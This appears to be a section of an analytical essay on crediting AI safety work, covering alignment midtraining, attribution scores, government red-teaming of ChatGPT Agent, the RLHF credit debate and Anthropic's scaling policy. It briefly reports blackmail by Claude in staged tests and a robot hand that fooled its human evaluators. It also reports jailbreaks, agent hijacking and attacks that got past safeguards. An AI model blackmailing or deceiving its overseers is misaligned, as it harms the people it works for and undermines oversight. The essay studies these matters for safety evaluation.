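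After identical post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. An evaluator who tested the model before post-training would therefore blame the documents for harm, while one who tested it afterwards would credit them with an improvement. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they had read about earlier.

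Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, offer a general way to attribute a model's behaviour to the stages of its development. They define a stage's effect as a counterfactual contribution:

effect of a stage = performance of the final model − performance had training skipped that stage's updates

Retraining a model with each stage left out in turn would take a lot of computation, so an estimator uses records of the original training to estimate each stage's effect. Each training step slightly changes the model's parameters. The estimator calculates how later steps would have amplified or reduced that change, then multiplies what remains by the sensitivity of the final performance to each parameter. For example, suppose a step raises one parameter by 0.5, later training leaves a fifth of that change, and performance rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter. The step's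 score is 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3. Adding up the scores of all the steps in a stage gives its *Accountability Attribution Score*, or AA-Score.

To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained several models with one stage missing and compared the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the measured effects:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
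|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

They show mathematically that the possible error can grow exponentially with the amount of training that follows a stage. Early stages are therefore the hardest to judge in principle, although in the X-ray test the last stage had the weakest correlation. The scores also helped find faults. A model for detecting toxic comments had learned to associate toxicity with mentions of race, gender or religion. When the researchers divided its training into ten stages and skipped the three with the highest scores for this association, the association weakened.

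The AA-Score estimates the effect of removing two stages together by adding their separate effects. It therefore can't detect an interaction between them, which is an important limitation for dividing credit. The method also needs detailed training records, which outsiders rarely have, and Zhang and colleagues say its use on large models remains an open question.

Tracing behaviour to individual training examples may be harder still. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a hidden behaviour in a model during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Late in training, the usual attribution methods could appear to find the attempts that taught the behaviour when they were really picking out fluent text.

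### Who else would have found the method?

Even a perfect ablation shows only how a method affected a model. It compares training with and without the method, so it can't show whether the developer would have got the same method from someone else if the original contributor hadn't provided it.

Tice and colleagues, none of whom worked at Anthropic, published their results on documents about well-behaved AIs in January 2026, four months before Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up on their work in March. Other developers could therefore have learned of the general approach without Anthropic's article, so its counterfactual contribution to the rest of the industry looks fairly small on this point.

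Anthropic was already using its methods in Claude Opus 4.5, which Tice and colleagues used to write their test questions, so it can't have got the idea from their finished paper. If Anthropic would otherwise have waited for that paper, its researchers made Claude models safer some months sooner. Both teams may also have drawn on the older suggestion that models learn to behave dangerously from stories about dangerous AIs. If so, someone else might well have tried the same remedy.

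The advice data has no such obvious counterpart. The nearest work in this period is *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, from OpenAI in June 2026. They rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the areas they had trained on. Because their article appeared a month after Anthropic's, its date alone can't establish that OpenAI would have reached the same result independently.

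New training methods may also become easier to replace. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI systems proposed training methods and data for ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the best methods significantly reduced all ten. If a developer can have an AI system search for a remedy as soon as a test reveals a problem, the first person to publish that remedy may have made it available only a few days sooner.

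## What outside testers can claim

Outside testers find problems for a developer to fix, as in the evaluation that exposed blackmail by Claude. Their contribution depends on what the developer does about the problem and how soon someone else would have reported it. It is easiest to judge when a tester reports a particular flaw and the developer repairs it on a known date.

### A repair within one business day

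In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and uses software on a person's behalf. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had early access and continued testing after the release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found a way past them. Its combined attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

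The speed of the repair is strong evidence that the report caused it. If OpenAI had been going to fix the flaws anyway, and was equally likely to do so on any of the next 250 business days, the chance of a repair on the first day after the report would be 1 in 250, or 0.004. If the chance of a repair that fast in response to the report was 0.20, the likelihood ratio is 50. OpenAI also credits CAISI, so there is little doubt that CAISI helped.

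It is much harder to tell how much harm CAISI prevented. The 50% success rate measures only how well the attack worked for CAISI's experts. How many users would have been harmed depends on whether an attacker would have found the same flaws before somebody else reported them.

### What changed before the launch

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the results of this and other testing before the product's release:

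| Testers | Findings | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 7 universal attacks over four rounds | Patched all 7 |
| 16 experts with biosafety-related doctorates | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk threshold | Patched each of the 16 or ruled that its content was allowed |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | 3 partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours | No specific repair reported |

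A universal attack is a single strategy that defeats the safeguards for many different requests. UK AISI has the clearest claim, because OpenAI patched everything in its row. But OpenAI had not yet sent the patched system back for the institute to retest, so the card is better evidence that OpenAI acted than that the patches worked. The 16 experts have a vaguer claim, because OpenAI didn't publish how many of their 16 serious submissions led to a patch and how many it ruled acceptable. The number of repairs could be anywhere from none to 16.

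OpenAI later said that UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. That total covers work up to the release of GPT-5 in August and may include some of the seven attacks, so adding the two figures could count the same flaws twice. Some reports led to product changes, others to better enforcement or extra training for the filters. OpenAI also relays the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would probably have triggered enough warnings for OpenAI to ban them.

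Without UK AISI, OpenAI would still have had the other testers in the table and its own staff. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. The institute's counterfactual contribution is therefore only what the other testers and OpenAI's staff would have missed or found later.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Security researchers have studied this question for ordinary software and call it *rediscovery*. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report by Ablon and Bogart for the think tank RAND, examined a private stockpile of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. Other people had found 0.87% of them after 90 days and 5.7% after a year, as CyberScoop reported. After 14 years the figure was 40%.

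In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found more rediscovery among 2,679 vulnerabilities from four software projects. At least two parties had separately reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, whose records were incomplete. For example, OpenSSL's list credits a Google researcher with finding the Heartbleed flaw but omits the Finnish company that found it independently within days.

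Neither study measures exactly what an evaluator needs. Herr and colleagues' rate is probably too low, because people stop reporting a flaw once the developer has repaired it. Without the first finder, the flaw would have stayed open longer and others would have had more time to find it. The RAND flaws stayed secret, which makes them a better comparison, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and possibly unusual. The collection's owners may also have preferred flaws they expected nobody else to find.

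Sometimes the developer has already found the flaw that an outsider reports. Herr and colleagues describe a Chrome flaw that Google found internally on 17 January 2015, 19 days before an outside programme reported it. An evaluator who saw only the outside report and the later repair could easily give the outsider too much credit.

At the RAND rate, there would be a 94% chance of nobody else finding a given flaw within a year. That is probably too high for ChatGPT Agent, a new product that many people were testing. The security company Aurascape (2025) reported a different flaw in the product on 4 August 2025 and announced that OpenAI had patched it within two weeks. By September OpenAI had also repaired a flaw that the security firm Radware found in another of its agents, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). These cases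 show that others were also finding flaws in OpenAI's agents, but not that anyone was close to finding the two that CAISI found.

### Rediscovery now that AI finds flaws

By 2026 duplicate reports had become common in some projects. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicates every day, "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to new kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are reported more than once. That is one developer's impression, but it is well above the 12.7% from 2017.

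Experiments also suggest that many flaws found by AI can be found again, though not reliably on the first attempt. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave AI systems files containing flaws that AI had already found. The systems found most of them again, but no single run was enough. Repeated scans found more, and dividing the same number of scans among different models found more still, because the models missed different flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found three of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, but succeeded in only 5 of 18 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once and Kimi K2 never did. A tester who finds a flaw with a widely available model is therefore fairly easy to replace if many other people are running similar searches.

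Developers can run these searches too. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared public vulnerability records from January to October 2026 with the same months of 2025. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues think the owners of code may have gained the most from AI so far. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI described its automated search for flaws in a browser agent. If such a search would have caught the two flaws CAISI found, CAISI brought the repair forward by about five months, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have.

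An outside tester can report a flaw that has already been patched. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 such flaws in Anthropic's search of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as patched only if the patch came after Anthropic's report. This rule excludes those 18 but still includes any flaw that the software's maintainers were about to patch anyway.

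A replacement tester also has to get the developer to act. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% in programmes that sent selected reports. These programmes covered different software and kinds of flaw, so the reporting method may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who found the same flaws as CAISI but reported them among 500 doubtful ones might not have got them fixed in a day, or at all.

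### When the next finder is an attacker

Easy rediscovery makes a tester more replaceable, but it can also make the tester's report more urgent. Suppose that other honest testers would find a flaw at a rate of *t* per month, so that the average wait is 1/*t* months, and that attackers would find it at a rate of *a* per month. If these rates stay constant, and the developer repairs the flaw as soon as an honest tester reports it, then

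expected months of attacks prevented = [a / (a + t)] × (1 / t)

The first part is the chance that an attacker gets there first. The second is how long, on average, the attacker could then use the flaw before an honest tester reported it. (The formula assumes that the developer wouldn't notice the attacks.)

| Average wait for another honest tester | Average wait for an attacker | Chance that the attacker is first | Expected months of attacks prevented |
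|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 50 months | 17% | 1.7 |
| 5 months | 25 months | 17% | 0.8 |
| 10 months | 25 months | 29% | 2.9 |

If AI makes both groups twice as fast, the original tester's contribution halves. If AI speeds up only the attackers, the contribution rises by about 70%. The same duplicate report can therefore count for or against a tester, depending on who else was looking.

### Access on the developer's terms

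UK AISI had access that ordinary users don't. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, internal policies and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. OpenAI also turned off the account bans that would have interrupted the tests. The institute was hard to replace because an independent tester with a normal account would have missed some of the failures it found or taken much longer to find them. But attackers lack this access too, and OpenAI acknowledges that they would have had much more difficulty finding certain failures. The flaws that are hardest to find without special access may therefore be among the least likely to cause harm.

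CAISI helped to analyse a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. With that many participants, if one had missed a particular weakness, another might well have found it, and so might an attacker.

A developer that grants access deserves some credit for what testers find, but it also influences what they can find. For the biological tests before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, both government institutes used specific queries that OpenAI supplied. An institute that finds no flaw under such conditions can't claim to have shown that the whole product is safe, because a dangerous question missing from the list might have exposed a flaw that nobody repaired.

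OpenAI also wrote both accounts of this testing. Its admission that an outsider took control of its product is fairly credible because it goes against OpenAI's interests. Its praise for the two institutes is weaker evidence, because OpenAI wanted to present the partnerships as a model for the industry. Even when outsiders write the account, as METR did in October 2026, the developer may hold a veto. Developers can also leave out reports they rejected or were slow to act on, which are the cases an evaluator most needs for comparison.

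An evaluator checking OpenAI's account would want the institutes' original reports, OpenAI's list of the flaws it already knew about when each report arrived, and test results for the repairs. UK AISI could supply some of this. It now publishes results under its own name, including an evaluation of GPT-5.5's hacking abilities that it lists among its 2026 work. But testing a model's abilities doesn't show what the developer changed in response.

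### Better-informed governments

UK AISI's main purpose is to inform governments, and repairs are only part of its work. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, report that it evaluated 16 models that year. They say these evaluations give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". They also credit the institute with helping to build an international network and releasing Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations, which other governments and some leading developers use.

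Sixteen evaluations are an output, like a count of published papers. They reduce harm only if someone makes a better decision because of them:

expected value of a finding = chance that it changes the decision × improvement from the change

If a test result has a 20% chance of persuading a government to require a safeguard, and the safeguard would prevent 500 harmful incidents, the result prevents 100 incidents on average. If ministers would have required the safeguard anyway, the result prevents none, however accurate it is. Ministers often have other advisers. Ilott and Leung themselves mention a warning from Britain's cyber agency that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks.

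The institute's international influence is also hard to isolate. Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that other countries had created similar institutes "in UK AISI's image", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain's institute was the first, but that doesn't prove it influenced the others, as Mackie's factory hooters show. The arrival of powerful chatbots could have led several governments to set up institutes even if Britain hadn't. Documents showing that another government copied the British design, or dropped a different plan after seeing it, would be much better evidence.

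There seems to be no published independent evaluation of UK AISI's impact. In its evaluation strategy, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), lists general difficulties such as the lack of counterfactuals, the years that benefits can take to appear and the indirect links between programmes and outcomes. Outside scrutiny is still possible despite such problems. The public funder of a different national body, the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the institute and concluded that it needed significant change. In *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, UKRI also promises an independent assessment of the institute's new plan and success criteria.

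An evaluation of UK AISI could start with one government decision and compare the advice officials drafted before they saw the institute's results with the advice they gave afterwards. The evaluator would also need to check whether the cyber agency or a developer had already told the officials the same thing. Ilott and Leung say the institute can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The evaluator would therefore probably need security clearance, and the public might see only a summary.

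## Who gets credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. By 2023 it had become the main way to prepare language models for release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). Several of its developers wanted to make AI safer, but RLHF was also used to train ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of investment into AI. Anyone who credits these developers with safer chatbots therefore has to consider whether they also sped up a technology they thought dangerous.

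### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into a more obedient one, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer.
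3. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as collecting ratings, fitting the reward model and training against it, so they treat imitation as only preparation. The distinction matters for credit because some people think imitation alone would have produced nearly as good a chatbot.

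The reward model turns comparisons into scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula from a 1952 method for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. For two answers, A and B, it is

probability that people prefer A = e^(score of A) / [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)]

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

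A model that pursues the score alone may drift into strange text that the reward model overrates. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

adjusted reward = score − β × ln(probability of the answer now / probability originally)

The number β sets how large the penalty is. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points.

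### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers were teaching machines through human ratings well before Christiano and colleagues published their method in 2017. The team writes that it follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and others in 2012 and 2014, and that it asks people for comparisons much as Wilson and others did in 2012. A system called TAMER had also learned a reward function from people, on simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues said their main advance was making the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder problems. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

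The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano later described how the work continued at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and credited several colleagues:

- Dario Amodei, then Christiano's manager, argued for using real human feedback in the 2017 project instead of simulated feedback.
- Alec Radford helped to build a first version for language models in mid-2017, which did not look promising enough to expand.
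- Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which got RLHF working on language models in 2019.
- Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort to use the results in OpenAI's products.
- Jan Leike took over Christiano's team in 2021.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to summarise articles, and it learned mostly to copy whole sentences. Raters preferred these copies to summaries written by people, possibly because they took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to Reddit posts, and Christiano recalls that by then the method seemed ready for products.

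InstructGPT had 20 authors and about 40 contractors. In its best-known result, raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Besides RLHF, the smaller model was trained to imitate written answers, so the result comes from all three training steps together, though people often cite it as a measure of what RLHF can do.

John Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, according to Stanford HAI's profile *John Schulman*. He also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and had developed PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used. He was one of several people who helped bring about RLHF as developers now use it. Any percentage division of credit among them would depend on whether Amodei's advice, the contractors' rankings and the earlier academic papers each count as separate contributions.

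### Ten billion dollars or a few days?

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, but that having it sooner was still useful because more ambitious safety methods build on it. One of these is *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Christiano also thought the harm from speeding up AI was small. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days.

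Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. That figure covers the whole product, although people often attribute it to RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which makes its share at least $5 billion.

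Christiano called $10 billion unreasonable and asked how much AI investment there was in total. Habryka guessed that it was $200–500 billion for 2023, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation was due to the success of particular products. By those guesses, product success accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that to reach $10 billion. Habryka found this plausible for the most successful AI product so far. The calculation only checks the $10 billion figure against other guesses. Another reader thought the investment total was far too high, since companies could hardly hire enough people to spend that much.

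Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka defined investment, the two were much closer:

| Estimate | Whose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Christiano | Speed-up from Christiano's own work, 2017–20 |
| $10 billion | Habryka | Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT |
| 2–5% | Christiano, using Habryka's figures | The $10 billion as a share of a year's investment |
| 1–4 weeks | Christiano | Delay to powerful AI if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
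| 8–16 weeks | Habryka | Speed-up from ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition |

Christiano said 2–5% was probably acceptable. Habryka estimated a longer delay because he thought money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards very powerful AI, making it perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made competition much fiercer.

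The figures of a few days and a few weeks are compatible because they estimate the effect of removing different things. One is for removing a single researcher's work over four years and the other is for removing a product that depended on many people, so neither measures the effect of removing RLHF alone.

The two also disagreed about arithmetic. Christiano objected that if ChatGPT, Google's decisions, better chips and every other influence each got credit on this scale, the total would far exceed the variation there was to explain. A reader answered that counterfactual contributions often add up to more than the total. Christiano then offered a correction that helps Habryka. When causes are independent, their squared effects (their variances) add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each be worth $10 billion,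 because

100 × 10² = 100²

An effect of $10 billion is therefore arithmetically possible, though nothing in the exchange establishes that it happened.

Christiano has an obvious interest in a low estimate, and he acknowledged in the same discussion that people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work. Habryka had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI, so a high estimate would vindicate him.

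### What would a chatbot without RLHF have been like?

Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In his view it succeeded because it was easy to use, OpenAI had designed it for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved.

Two OpenAI models seem to offer a test of RLHF's effect. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes the data company Scale on how they differ. The older model, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate answers written by people and highly rated samples from models. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and came out in the same week as ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Someone who used OpenAI's models most days agreed and said the clearest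 jump in quality had come with 002. Another user had found 002 unimpressive in conversation and, on the day ChatGPT came out, thought it was much better.

OpenAI may also have changed the training data or other methods between 002 and 003, so RLHF might not explain the whole difference. More basically, 002 had already learned from samples that people had rated highly, so comparing it with 003 can show what reinforcement learning added to another way of using human ratings, but not what a chatbot would have been like without them.

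Habryka found a second test in Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which users called Sydney. In February 2023, it behaved so badly that he considered it "economically unviable". The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product.

That argument rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods, and Microsoft may have done the training badly. Another participant noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while 002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to plant pages that would influence it.

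The Bing case reveals a weakness in the comparison between 002 and 003. Tests on ordinary tasks measure typical answers, but a company may withdraw a chatbot because of its worst ones. One reader guessed that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent bad ones. If that is right, Christiano's "modest" difference could still have determined whether OpenAI had a product.

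InstructGPT offers a cleaner comparison than either, because Ouyang and colleagues trained both versions from the same 175-billion-parameter model. Raters preferred the version trained with all three steps over the one trained only by imitation 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This counts against the view that imitation works just as well. But the imitation-only version had learned only from answers written by people, whereas 002 had also learned from the best outputs of models, so OpenAI's real alternative to RLHF in 2022 was probably better than the one tested here.

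### Would someone else have developed it?

Christiano thought Schulman was the person most likely to have done the work in his place. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success anyway. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up AI. Habryka wanted examples of companies that had set up RLHF without Christiano's influence, and he excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

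Ziegler and colleagues mention that in 2019 Böhm and others were also training a reward model on human judgements of summaries and using reinforcement learning to improve the summaries. The technique would therefore probably have reached language models without OpenAI's team. Böhm's work is weaker evidence that this would have happened without the 2017 paper, which could have influenced both groups, and it is no evidence that a company would soon have built a popular chatbot.

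Schulman has since said that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's interview summary *John Schulman*. If so, no one took the opportunity for years. That makes it harder to assume that a rival would have appeared within weeks, although growing interest in language models after GPT-3 would have made a rival more likely in 2022 than in 2018.

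### If it was bound to happen

A critic in the same discussion argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference and deserves no credit, and that if they wouldn't have, the work was harmful because it made AI more powerful and profitable.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most contributions to science and engineering consist of doing things sooner. By the critic's logic, nobody who made language models larger would have affected the arrival of powerful AI either, since somebody else would have done it eventually. If others would not have done the work, its harms still have to be weighed against its benefits.

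This answers the dilemma but doesn't settle whether the work was good on balance. If being replaceable reduces the blame for speeding up AI, it also reduces the credit for helping safety research. Habryka recalled that supporters of RLHF had earlier argued the work would probably not happen without them, and that the dispute had been about whether it would help companies sell AI. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually.

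Even work that others would have done later can be worthwhile if it brings the benefits forward by longer than the harms. In Christiano's view, safety researchers had RLHF years before it was worth much money, and companies would have developed it for themselves when it was. Suppose that researchers got RLHF 36 months sooner, that each month was worth 1 unit, and that commercial AI advanced 6 months sooner at a cost of 4 units a month. Then

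net benefit = (36 × 1) − (6 × 4) = 12 units

However, the argument against the work's value that Christiano found most convincing was that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well even with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with much smaller models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers might therefore have lost little by waiting. If they could make good use of RLHF in only 12 of the 36 months, the same sum gives 12 − 24 = −12 units. With these invented figures, the work does net harm even though commercial AI gained only six months.

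### How much safer did it make the models?

The InstructGPT experiments give RLHF a mixed record on safety. Compared with GPT-3, the trained models did as follows:

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Making up facts in tasks such as summarising a given text | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Toxic output when told to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic output with no such instruction | About the same |
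| Toxic output when asked for it | Much more |
| Social bias | No clear improvement |

The model trained only by imitation was the least toxic, although raters liked it least. So the reinforcement learning step, which distinguishes RLHF from imitation, can't be credited with reducing toxicity in this experiment. Ouyang and colleagues also let their models carry out harmful requests, and suggested training them to refuse some of these in future work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but in that brief statement it didn't specify how much of the reduction came from each step.

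The same experiments help explain why RLHF was attractive to companies. Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in this kind of alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Such a low cost gives a safety method a good chance of being adopted, and it also makes AI easier to sell.

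RLHF rewards what evaluators approve of, which may not be what is good, and better execution can't remove this limit. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the viewer, because the evaluators couldn't tell the difference. In another study, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Critics of RLHF worry that it hides such problems by making models look well behaved. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

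More recent evidence concerns safety training as a whole. Claude's blackmail in staged tests showed the limits of safety training based on chats, and METR's reviewers gave safety training little of the credit for the low risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models. Neither finding is about RLHF alone, but both make it hard to credit RLHF with more than better behaviour in ordinary conversation. Even there, Christiano thinks people overestimate how much RLHF changes a model compared with the training developers would otherwise have used. If he is right, RLHF's inventors deserve less credit for safer chatbots than they often get, and less blame for ChatGPT.

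## What responsible scaling policies changed

A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published plan stating which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it needs once a model has those capabilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

People who credit these policies with making AI safer may mean that Anthropic's policy changed Anthropic, that it led other developers to follow, or that any published commitment makes a company behave better. All three claims face the common-cause problem that Mackie illustrated with factory hooters, because leaders who worry enough to write a policy might have tightened their safeguards without one.

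### Inside Anthropic

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the policy's effects. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined in January 2025. He wanted these policies to act as "forcing functions", meaning public targets that a company would be embarrassed to miss.

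Karnofsky's best example concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk without them was low. The protections are meant to stop Claude from helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Claude became harder to jailbreak on these subjects than it would have been without "something very much like the RSP".

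Karnofsky says researchers gave priority to new filters for dangerous content largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The filters needed help from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Without a shared target, he thinks, only some teams would have made the effort, and protection would have been weak. Anthropic's published report on the safeguards also helped, because when someone proposed a change to the filters, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

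This is a reasonable answer to the hooter problem, because leaders' worry alone doesn't get a dozen busy teams to cooperate. But "something very much like the RSP" could include a private target set by the chief executive. If that would have worked as well, publishing the policy contributed little. One way to find out more would be to compare the goals named in the policy with safety goals that Anthropic's leaders cared about equally but left out.

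According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy led the company to expand its security work, especially to prevent theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Karnofsky approves of the expansion but worries that, as a result, routine security, which protects against many kinds of attack, got too little attention. If he is right, the policy's net benefit was smaller than the progress on its stated goals suggests.

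Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't. He believes Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data, so by that standard the limits made almost no difference.

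The policy's higher thresholds had worse effects. People understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protections that quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Anyone who concluded that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore do the company great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not yet that capable, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but a policy could make a company's risk assessments less reliable if admitting danger would harm the company this much.

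Karnofsky has a stake in the policy's reputation, like many witnesses in a contribution analysis. He reports its failures and takes responsibility for some of them, which makes him more believable than a designer who reported only successes. However, he also led version 3, and he gives those failures as his reasons for replacing the old policy and the success with jailbreaks as his reason for keeping public targets. Documents from the time, such as a plan assigning researchers to the filters in order to meet ASL-3, would be better evidence.

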